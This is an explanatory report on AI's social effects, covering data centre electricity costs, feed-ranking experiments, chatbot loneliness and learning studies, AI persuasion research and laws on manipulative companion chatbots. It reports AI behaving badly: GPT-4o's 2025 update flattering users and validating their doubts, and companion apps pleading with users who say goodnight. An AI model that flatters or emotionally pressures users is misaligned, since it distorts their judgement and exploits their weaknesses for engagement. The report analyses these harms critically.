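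By October 2026, developers had cancelled over $260 billion of data center projects that year, according to Heatmap figures in Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026). Local opposition probably stopped some of these projects, but others may have lacked a customer, a power connection or financing.

A town that wants the project can bargain for a community benefit agreement, a contract in which the developer promises things like noise limits, local hiring or payments to residents. Its value depends on who can sue if the developer breaks a promise and how much the developer must pay. The National Law Review advises developers to consider such agreements to reduce the risk of a ballot challenge. That risk gives residents some bargaining power before a vote, but they can lose most of it once they have signed. Most agreements for AI sites are too recent to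 show whether companies will honour them over the decades a data centre might operate.

### Do data centres raise household bills?

Electricity prices depend on how a utility spreads its costs. Suppose it spends $1 billion a year on power stations and lines and sells 10 TWh, so it must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Then a data centre adds 2 TWh of demand. If the existing system can meet this demand, the utility spreads the same $1 billion over 12 TWh and the price falls to 8.3 cents. But if the utility has to spend another $400 million a year and charges everyone for it, the price rises to 11.7 cents, and the original customers pay $167 million a year more than before.

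Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that, between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in US states where demand grew more. North Dakota's demand grew by more than a third, and its average price fell after adjusting for inflation. But much of that growth came when the grid still had spare capacity.

Electricity supply is now tighter in the region served by PJM, a grid operator covering all or part of 13 states, including Virginia. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations to promise to be available. Its independent market monitor estimated that data centres, including some not yet built, added $23.1 billion to the cost of three recent auctions, almost half the total. Spread evenly over PJM's 67 million people, this is about $115 each per year, although businesses pay a large part of it. The estimate may be somewhat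 high because it compares the real auctions with ones that had less demand but the same supply, and some power stations might have closed without data centres.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, identified 130 transmission projects that regulators approved in 2024 in seven PJM states solely to connect data centres. The projects cost $4.3 billion, and utilities passed more than 95% of that on to customers in general.

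Virginia's legislative auditors found that data centres were paying their fair share of electricity costs under the rates of the time. But they expected the typical household served by Dominion, the state's largest utility, to pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, after inflation, because all customers share the cost of the new power stations and lines that data centre growth requires.

Regulators can change who pays for the grid capacity that data centres reserve. In July 2025 Ohio's commission approved a special rate for the utility AEP Ohio, under which a new data centre above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the power it reserves, for up to 12 years. A company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 therefore pays for 85, so other customers don't have to cover the cost of the unused lines. Soon after companies had to make this financial commitment, requests to connect fell from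 about 30 gigawatts to 13.

Many other states could adopt a rule like this, since their commissions already set rates, and it directly addresses the voters' most common complaint. But it does nothing about noise, water or land, and it can't keep wholesale prices down when power is scarce.

### Do corporations direct the planet's resources?

Critics of the industry who say that a few corporations now direct the planet's resources are greatly exaggerating in the case of electricity and water. Aluminium smelters use about twice as much electricity as all the world's data centres, and the public does not vote on how much aluminium they produce. Data centres accounted for less than a tenth of the growth in electricity demand in 2025.

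The claim is stronger for new investment, since the IEA finds that five technology companies now spend more than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas. It is strongest for memory chips, which phones, laptops and AI servers all need. In a December 2026 forecast by the market research firm IDC, supply agreements and AI orders tie up about half of the available capacity (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*).

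IDC forecasts that the average smartphone will cost $682 in 2027, after price rises of 28.7% in 2026 and 16.5% in 2027. It expects shipments to fall from 1.27 billion phones in 2025 to 953 million in 2027, and shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million to about 180 million. New memory factories should open in 2028, but they will supply AI first because it pays better, according to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026). In August, IDC was still predicting a price rise of only about 7%, so the 2027 figures could change a lot.

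An economist could reply that this is how markets are supposed to work. Prices ration a scarce good among its buyers, and high prices encourage companies to build more factories. Nobody has to decide how many chips a hospital, a bank or an AI lab deserves, and a committee would probably decide badly. The benefits of AI also go to users everywhere, while local voters mostly notice the noise and pylons. But data centres bring in local revenue too. They provide more than a third of general revenue in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of them.

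Planning the use of these resources is difficult, but prices do not always reflect costs. Developers pay less when they receive tax exemptions or when grid charges fall on other customers, and pollution often has no price. In Memphis, Elon Musk's xAI ran its data centre partly on gas turbines at the site. Environmental lawyers counted 35 turbines in spring 2025, before the company had an air permit, and the county health department permitted 15 that July. The IEA expects on-site gas plants to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts to data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

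Prices also depend on what buyers can pay, which is different from what they need. IDC expects the phone industry's revenue to rise 1.9% in 2027 while the number of phones sold falls 12.6%. Manufacturers can do well by serving richer customers, and people who can no longer buy a $150 phone have no public hearing where they can object.

Local votes cannot settle how many resources AI should use in total, because each town decides only about its own land. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a national halt to all construction of AI data centres, which he argues "will give democracy a chance to catch up". Congress had not approved a halt by June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*. In a September poll by The New York Times and Siena University, 56% of voters favoured limits on AI data centres and 38% favoured a total ban,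 according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026).

A national halt would stop clean, well-sited projects along with bad ones, and companies might build abroad instead. It would also make existing data centres more valuable when five companies already own most of the world's AI compute. Supporters can answer that Congress has little reason to write rules while construction continues. New York's pause avoids part of the problem because it lasts at most a year and gives officials a specific task to finish in that time. A national halt would be easier to defend if it had a similar deadline and exempted sites that pay their full grid costs and meet published limits on water use and pollution.

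## Do AI products harm attention, judgement or learning?

Critics of AI products worry most about chatbots and about social media feeds, in which AI chooses what each person sees. They say that companies design both to hold people's attention, and that this wastes users' time, weakens their judgement and sometimes harms their education. Researchers have tested several of these claims in large experiments. There is fairly strong evidence that letting AI do their work harms students, and much weaker evidence that these products cause loneliness or political division.

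### How a company ranks the posts in a feed

A social media company can choose from thousands of posts to show a user. Its software estimates the probability that the user will like, reply to, share or report each one. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results for each post and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. Choosing the weights to maximise users' time or activity on the platform is called engagement optimisation.

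X, then called Twitter, published its formula for ranking posts in 2023. According to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, so one reply to an angry post about immigration would count as much as 27 likes on a friend's holiday photo.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 13.5 | Score if a reply weighs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
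| Holiday photo | 10% | 0.5% | 0.118 | 0.055 |
| Angry post | 2% | 3% | 0.415 | 0.040 |

With the 2023 weights, the angry post scores more than three times as high as the photo. If X cut the weight of a reply below 1.6, the photo would come first, even with the same posts and the same user. The company's staff can change that weight whenever they like.

Some weights protect users. Twitter's 2023 formula counted heavily against a post if the user was likely to click "not interested", and it apparently left out whether the user would pause on the post while scrolling. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed both choices, because people often stop to stare at things they would never share or recommend. In January 2026, X published the code for a newer formula that does count viewing time, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm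 source code drops*. Each predicted second has a weight of 0.004, so 125 seconds of viewing equal one certain like, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. Viewing time can still matter at that small weight, because people look at far more posts than they like.

### What happened when researchers changed the feed

In the summer of 2023, researchers randomly assigned 4,965 consenting American users of X to its ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among the 1,206 people who had used the chronological feed before, those who switched to the ranked feed used X more and their opinions shifted to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to see Ukraine's president positively.

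People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not change their views. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after the ranking is gone. This could also explain why researchers who switched off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no political effects.

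The experiment is good evidence that the owner of a feed can shift its users' opinions. It doesn't show that Elon Musk did so on purpose, since the ranked feed already favoured right-wing posts in 2016, years before he bought the company. The result comes from the minority of users who had avoided the default feed, and several of the differences were barely statistically significant. Neither switch made people more hostile to the other party or less satisfied with their lives.

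Ranking social media posts differently might do some good. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new ranking formulas on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. Its 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that left some people's feeds unchanged and rearranged the others, for example by moving up posts that showed curiosity or compassion, or by adding news from credible outlets. On average, the new feeds shrank the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the reduction equalled roughly two and a half years of growth. But the new feeds had no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news, and users reported slightly worse experiences. The extension worked only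 on desktop computers, so a company that changed its own app might see larger effects.

These researchers measured time, mood and opinions, but not whether feeds make it harder to concentrate. Heavy users of short videos tend to do worse on tests of attention, but people who struggle to concentrate may watch more short videos. In an experiment reported in 2025, Noah Castelo and colleagues asked 467 people to block the internet on their phones for two weeks, and the participants' sustained attention improved. The block removed email, maps and games as well as feeds, so it is plausible but unproven that feeds in particular harm attention.

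### How a chatbot learns to flatter

The reward used to train a chatbot can combine measures such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has half the weight of quality, the honest answer gets the higher reward, 1.05 to 0.95. If the two have equal weight, the flattering answer gets the higher reward, 1.4 to 1.3, and the model learns to flatter.

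In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. One of several changes was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Some of the company's testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the small group of users who tried it liked it, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

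OpenAI promised to test new models for flattery and to let a bad result block a launch. It did not promise to stop training on user feedback, which it still called useful. In August 2025, it reported that its next main model, GPT-5, flattered users in under 6% of replies to prompts designed to elicit flattery, down from 14.5%, although the company chose the test itself. Many users missed GPT-4o's warmth and complained, so OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

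The users who complained may not have been good judges of how GPT-4o affected them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes an experiment in which people talked to either a flattering chatbot or a more neutral one about a personal conflict. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot felt more certain that they were in the right and were less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more likely to want to use it again. The researchers asked about intentions right after the conversation, so they could not tell whether anyone's relationships suffered. But their result suggests that a company can't rely on its users to object to flattery.

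### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

In the best-known trial, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

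The differences between these groups were tiny. For instance, people with personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier on a scale from 1 to 4 than people who chose their own topics. Overall, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but every group used a chatbot, so the season or another outside factor could explain both changes.

Critics most often cite the finding that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how long to chat, though. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but someone who went through a break-up in the second week might have become lonelier and chatted more as a result.

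Studies of companion apps, which people use as a friend or partner, also give little evidence of harm. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had people either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games. After 21 days, the two groups, 183 people in total, did not differ overall in loneliness or in their relationships with other people. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

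There is also some evidence of benefit. Participants in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) felt less lonely after each daily session over a week, although loneliness also fell in the control group. But *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being, through reduced contact with people. The trials lasted only weeks, so harm from years of use remains plausible.

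Trials of this size would also probably miss rare but severe harm. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 981 people would have only about a 9% chance of including even one such person. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and 50,000 of them would be seriously harmed at that rate. Lawsuits against chatbot companies allege such harm, including suicides, but experiments on volunteers cannot confirm or rule out those claims.

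### Do students learn less with AI?

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed 1,686 papers on AI in education. Only 52 met their standard for showing cause and effect. Students generally learned more when they used AI to explain material or guide their practice than when they had it do the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

The clearest harm comes from giving students a plain chatbot and then taking it away. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues found that Turkish high-school students who had practised maths with one scored 17% lower in a later exam than students who had never had it. A tutoring version that used guidance from teachers and withheld the answers caused almost none of this harm.

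That experiment used an older model and gave students a particular tool. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, studied what students did on their own. Using records from a maths platform in US schools and colleges, they compared text problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with problems based on graphs, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems. They also did relatively worse on text problems in supervised tests, where cheating was harder. A general loss of interest in maths should have affected both kinds of problem, so AI is the most likely explanation.

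In an experiment with 211 American undergraduates, those who used AI to study an unfamiliar subject knew more about it than those who used ordinary resources, both immediately afterwards and a week later. Students who mainly had AI draft their essays wrote better ones while they had it, but lost that advantage when they later wrote without it.

Giving students the answer can sometimes help them learn. In a trial with 199 American college students, those who got the correct answer and an explanation straight away did better afterwards than those whose chatbot offered hints first. Walker and colleagues suggest that the quality of the guidance may matter more than the type of tool.

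Students also often report a better learning experience with AI even when they learn no more than they would without it. A company that trained its AI tutor on students' ratings could therefore repeat OpenAI's mistake and make a product that students enjoy but learn little from. Teachers' use of AI can also harm students. When secondary teachers in Türkiye got an AI tool, their students' motivation fell, even though nobody had told the students about the tool. Average test scores did not change significantly.

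This evidence has large gaps. Most of the papers have not been peer reviewed, several have fewer than 60 participants, and only five of the newest 32 tested students in American schools. Hardly any show whether gains or losses last beyond a few weeks, so nobody knows how doing homework with AI throughout childhood would affect children.

### Can AI change people's minds?

AI can now persuade people in written conversation more effectively than expert humans can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The study compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted about something non-political.

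| Who did the persuading | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

The AI's main advantage was speed. It sent about 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted persuasion, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell them apart, and companies could exploit this weakness in people's judgement.

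In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI increased donations by 21 pence a person, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

But when Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again 5 to 10 months later, the shift produced by the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

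People in these experiments were paid to sit through an argument, but in ordinary life they can walk away. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary life in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used a normal chatbot, then had a single openly persuasive conversation with it, which moved opinion by 21 points.

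This result should reassure people who fear that a chatbot company could quietly change a nation's politics, because users may not bring up politics often enough for hidden persuasion to work. But a one-point shift can matter in a close vote, and a company could try to persuade users on many subjects at once. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could also gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign has access to the same AI.

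So far, there is little evidence of such influence outside experiments, as Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* Campaigns and their allies spent at least $187 million on AI-made adverts in the 2026 US midterms, over 90% of it for Republicans, many of whom lost. Analysts told NHPR that the adverts had made little difference (*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, 2026). This is weak evidence about how persuasive chatbots could be, because adverts can't respond to people as chatbots can.

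AI's ability to persuade can also improve people's judgement. In the experiments reported in *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with AI cut belief in conspiracy theories by about 9 to 14 points. The effect was not detectably weaker when participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, or when its answers were half as long. The result for shorter answers is evidence against the idea that AI persuades mainly by making many claims, and it suggests that a few good facts can be enough to weaken some false beliefs.

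### Do profits explain the designs?

A company that sells adverts earns more when people stay longer, and X's ranked feed kept people more engaged than its chronological one. But healthier designs do not always cost the company money. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, the alternative feeds cut daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and raised it by 0.32 minutes on X. If the costs are this small, a company that refuses to change may be acting more out of habit than to protect its profits.

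In 2024, faulty redactions in a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky exposed internal TikTok documents about the app's default limit of 60 minutes a day for teenagers. In the company's tests, the limit had cut average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, and a project manager had written that reducing time was not the goal. These documents suggest that TikTok tolerated a safety feature that barely worked, though the company said Kentucky had quoted them misleadingly. In a separate case, US school districts said in a filing that Meta had shelved research in 2020 after people who quit Facebook for a week reported less depression and loneliness. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed, and the districts' claim about its motive remains an allegation.

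The motive to prolong use is less clear for chatbots. Many users pay a flat monthly fee, and every answer adds to the company's computing costs, so a subscriber who chats all day can be unprofitable. According to OpenAI's account of the 2025 update, the company misread what its users' approval meant. It withdrew the update even though early users had liked it. But in early 2026, OpenAI began showing adverts to some ChatGPT users in the United States, which gives it a new reason to want longer conversations.

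## Which rules could stop companies from releasing manipulative AI?

A law against manipulative AI has to single out unfair ways of prolonging conversations, since some conversations are long because they are good. For example, when a user tells a companion app that it's time for bed, the AI character playing their friend might reply that it will be lonely and ask them to stay. In 2025, researchers at Harvard Business School studied 1,200 farewells to popular companion apps and found that roughly two in five got an emotionally manipulative reply. In their experiments, such replies produced up to 14 times as much activity after the goodbye, mostly because they made people curious or angry.

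### How could a court recognise manipulation?

Unlike persuasion, which is open, manipulation hides itself or exploits a weakness. A court must be able to test for that difference using evidence. How much people change their minds is a poor test, because Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found that one open conversation moved opinion far more than eight weeks of covert argument. A cap on how far a chatbot may change people's minds could therefore ban the open conversation while allowing the covert argument.

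A court could instead ask whether the influence would still work if users knew about it. If the app explained that its character sounds lonely because this keeps users talking, many users would presumably leave. Conversations with AI about conspiracy theories, however, persuaded people about as well when they knew that the AI would try to. The disclosure test would miss some harmful influence, since most gamblers know that casinos choose slot machines to make money, and some still can't stop. A law therefore also has to cover exploiting weaknesses, and somebody must decide which ones count. Loneliness is a hard case, because dating sites also advertise to lonely people and few voters would ban that.

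Lawmakers must also decide whether a company is liable only if it intended the manipulation. If a company rewards a model for longer sessions, the model may learn to sound hurt when users say goodbye without anyone intending it, much as GPT-4o learned to flatter. Requiring proof of intent would excuse that company, while judging only the effects could punish a company for something it could not have predicted. Asking what the company could reasonably have foreseen avoids both problems, and internal test results are good evidence of what it could have foreseen.

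Six laws and proposals could reach the companion app:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who could enforce it | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force since February 2025 | National regulators | 7% of worldwide turnover, or €35 million if higher |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November 2026 | National authorities and the European Commission | 6% of worldwide turnover |
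| EU KIDS Act | Proposed in September 2026 | Authorities under existing EU digital laws | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | State attorney general | $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Injured users | Actual damages, or $1,000 per violation if higher |
| Washington's HB 2225 | Takes effect in January 2027 | State attorney general and users | Damages and civil penalties |

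### The European ban and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans some manipulative AI. To enforce the ban, a regulator must prove that a system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique, and that the technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or does so, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The regulator must also prove that the technique leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A company can break the rule without intending to manipulate anyone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

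The distortion would be fairly easy to prove for the companion app. Suppose the company's tests show that 5% of users keep writing after a plain goodnight and 30% do after the lonely one. Then about 25 in every 100 users who got the lonely reply stayed because of it. Significant harm would be harder to prove, because twenty minutes of lost sleep hardly qualifies and trials of companion apps have found little harm on average. A regulator would need to build its case on the heaviest users. Article 5(1)(b), which covers exploiting people's age, disability or social situation, would suit a case about children, but it also requires significant harm.

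The European Commission's guidelines on the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI treat influence as lawful persuasion when it is transparent and respects people's autonomy. But the guidelines are non-binding, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. No regulator appears to have announced a fine against a chatbot company under the ban. Until a court interprets "significant harm", a company can reasonably expect that the ban won't affect its chatbot's goodnight messages.

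The proposed Digital Fairness Act would remove much of this obstacle. Its Article 10 would prohibit any online interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise distort their economic behaviour, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The ban would not require significant harm. The draft also counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. This matters for the companion app because the user who stays up late may not buy anything.

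The draft also bans ten specific tricks in all circumstances. They include presenting cancellation as the wrong choice and repeatedly asking customers to reconsider, according to the National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*. An AI character that begged users not to cancel their subscriptions would probably break these rules. If it begged them not to go to bed, a regulator would have to argue that it broke the general ban.

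*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that no EU legislative text had used the term "addictive design" in its operative provisions before the two 2026 proposals. The Commission would require companies to let users turn off features such as autoplay, streaks and simulated personal relationships if the company intends its design to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or could reasonably foresee that it would. But a companion app exists to simulate a relationship, so a user who turned that off would have little reason to keep the app. Letting users turn off only the pleading would be more useful.

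Several members of the European Parliament object that an off switch relies on users to stop themselves when the design undermines their self-control. The Social Democrats want addictive features off until a user turns them on, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. The campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) goes further in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), proposing that regulators presume a design unfair if it removes cues to stop or uses emotional profiling. Under that rule, a company would have to justify its AI's reply to a user's goodnight, which is a clear cue to stop.

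Adults have the right to choose their own entertainment, including a chatbot that acts like a clingy friend, and this is the strongest argument for leaving the features on. But it is a much stronger argument against banning the features than against turning them off by default, because adults would be just as free to turn them on. Changing the default might not change much, though, since TikTok's default time limit for teenagers barely reduced their use.

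Companies complain that the rules are vague. The British industry body techUK calls the general definition of manipulative design "somewhat vague" in *The Digital Fairness Act*, and the draft doesn't define when use becomes excessive. Vague rules are hardest on small firms, because a €50,000 legal review is trivial for Meta but takes a tenth of the revenue of a firm that takes in €500,000 a year. But exempting small firms would miss many of the products that worry officials most. When 44 US attorneys general wrote to AI companies in August 2025, the recipients included the companion-app makers Chai AI, Nomi AI and Luka as well as Google and Meta, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). A list of banned tricks is a better solution, because a firm with five employees can check its app against ten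 items.

The draft would let the Commission add manipulative practices to the list without a new law, although Parliament and the member states' governments could normally block an addition. This would help the law keep up with products that change every few months, but it would also give officials considerable power to define harm. Sibony and colleagues support this power and would extend it to offline practices. Parliament and the governments have yet to agree on any of this, and the rules would apply only 12 months after they entered into force.

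### US state laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243 requires companies to disclose that a companion chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must take measures against sexual content and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Injured users can sue the company.

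The companion app could follow all of these rules and still plead with its users every night. An earlier draft of the law would have required companies to stop their chatbots from offering rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but legislators removed that requirement. New York's law likewise relies on reminders and a procedure for suicidal users. A user may pay little attention to a reminder that the companion is software if it has just told them it is lonely.

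Washington's law comes much closer, because it requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent manipulative engagement techniques with minors, including simulated distress, guilt or abandonment when the user tries to end a conversation. A court could read the transcript and see whether the character claimed to be sad when a 15-year-old said goodnight, so it would not have to decide what manipulation means in general. But a company could replace the sad reply with something the legislators didn't list, such as a cliffhanger in a story. The law also doesn't protect adults.

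Companies can also challenge such laws under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The Supreme Court said in 2024 that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression, and a company might claim the same protection for a chatbot character's lines. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not ready to treat a chatbot's output as speech, and she allowed a mother to proceed with her lawsuit against the companion chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the judge's position.

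States have a good answer to a First Amendment challenge when an app responds to a customer's goodnight by saying it will miss them. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, and the app's claim is arguably a false statement that the company uses to sell more of its product. This argument is weaker when an adult knows the character is fictional and enjoys it as they would a novel. An app could handle this by letting adults ask for a possessive character, as long as nobody gets one by default.

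### Age limits and school bans

Courts can define age far more easily than manipulation. Since December 2025, Australia has required large social media companies to keep under-16s from holding accounts, and by mid-January the companies had removed about 4.7 million accounts. The number of children who stopped using social media could be lower, because some had several accounts and others may have opened new ones with a false age. LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that Britain has announced its own limit of 16.

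The EU's proposed KIDS Act would set age limits for social networks and video platforms. Children under 13 could not open social media accounts, but a parent could let them use some services for up to an hour a day. From 13 until they turned 15, they could have a restricted account supervised by a parent, and from 15 they could have their own, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Unveils Proposal for EU KIDS Act*. A 14-year-old could still use the companion app because these limits don't cover it. But the company would have to take measures against emotional dependency and inappropriate use of what the character remembers about a child, according to the National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that chatbots could no longer play the "human friend" to minors, Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports.

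To exclude children, a company has to check the age of every user, including adults who would rather not identify themselves to a companion app. The KIDS Act would require methods that preserve privacy, such as an EU app that confirms a person's age without the company keeping their documents. An age limit also leaves the product unchanged for anyone who passes the check, so teenagers get the full version as soon as they reach the required age. That is a good reason to pair age limits with rules on design.

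In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students. Such bans can keep chatbots out of lessons but not off children's own phones at home, where most conversations with a companion app would happen. They are also broader than the evidence supports, because they cover AI that explains material as well as AI that does the work for students. Districts could act more precisely by paying only for tutoring software that withholds answers until a student has tried the problem.

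### What lawsuits can do

A lawsuit doesn't require legislators to define manipulation in advance, because a judge or jury can decide afterwards whether a company acted unreasonably or misled people. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used them since childhood. The same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law. That law allows at most $5,000 per violation, so the jury must have counted at least 75,000 violations. The companies said they would appeal.

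The Los Angeles award is tiny for Meta, but thousands of similar claims are pending, and 2,000 awards of that size would cost $12 billion. A law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post did not block the case, because the case targeted features such as endless scrolling. Chatbot companies may have even less protection, since their own models write the messages.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging that minors "have become addicted to a tool that feigns human compassion" (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The suit combines consumer-protection claims with claims of negligence, defective design and failure to warn (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*). Penalties can reach $10,000 per violation, and the state says tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use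 ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. They allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable in ways that reinforce dangerous beliefs, misled the public about its safety and created a public nuisance, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). In a press release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), Arizona also alleges that OpenAI used "manipulative design tactics" to maximise compulsive use by minors.

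OpenAI responded that it had introduced age-specific protections, would keep improving safeguards such as parental controls and break reminders, and wanted to work with states on "realistic" policies, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that the company had also released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, after many of the events described in the complaints. No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true.

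The states also want OpenAI to stop developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Voters elected all eight attorneys general, so these suits are a form of public control. But a state judge who granted the states' request would be setting national policy on frontier models, using evidence about a consumer product from two opposing parties. A legislature could at least hear from everyone the decision affects.

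Users would have a hard time suing over the companion app themselves. Most lose only a little sleep, which is too little harm for a lawyer to take the case, and a user who suffers a breakdown has to prove that the app caused it. A state attorney general can avoid the first problem by seeking a penalty for each violation, without proving that each user was seriously injured. The company's own record of how users responded to different goodbyes would probably be the most important evidence.

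### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC would struggle to call the lonely goodnight unfair, since the user can avoid it by closing the app, but could argue that it is deceptive.

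In September 2025, the agency won a $2.5 billion settlement from Amazon over claims that the company had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without clear consent and made cancelling difficult. Those customers had lost money, however, and it would be harder to put a value on time lost to an AI product designed to be hard to leave.

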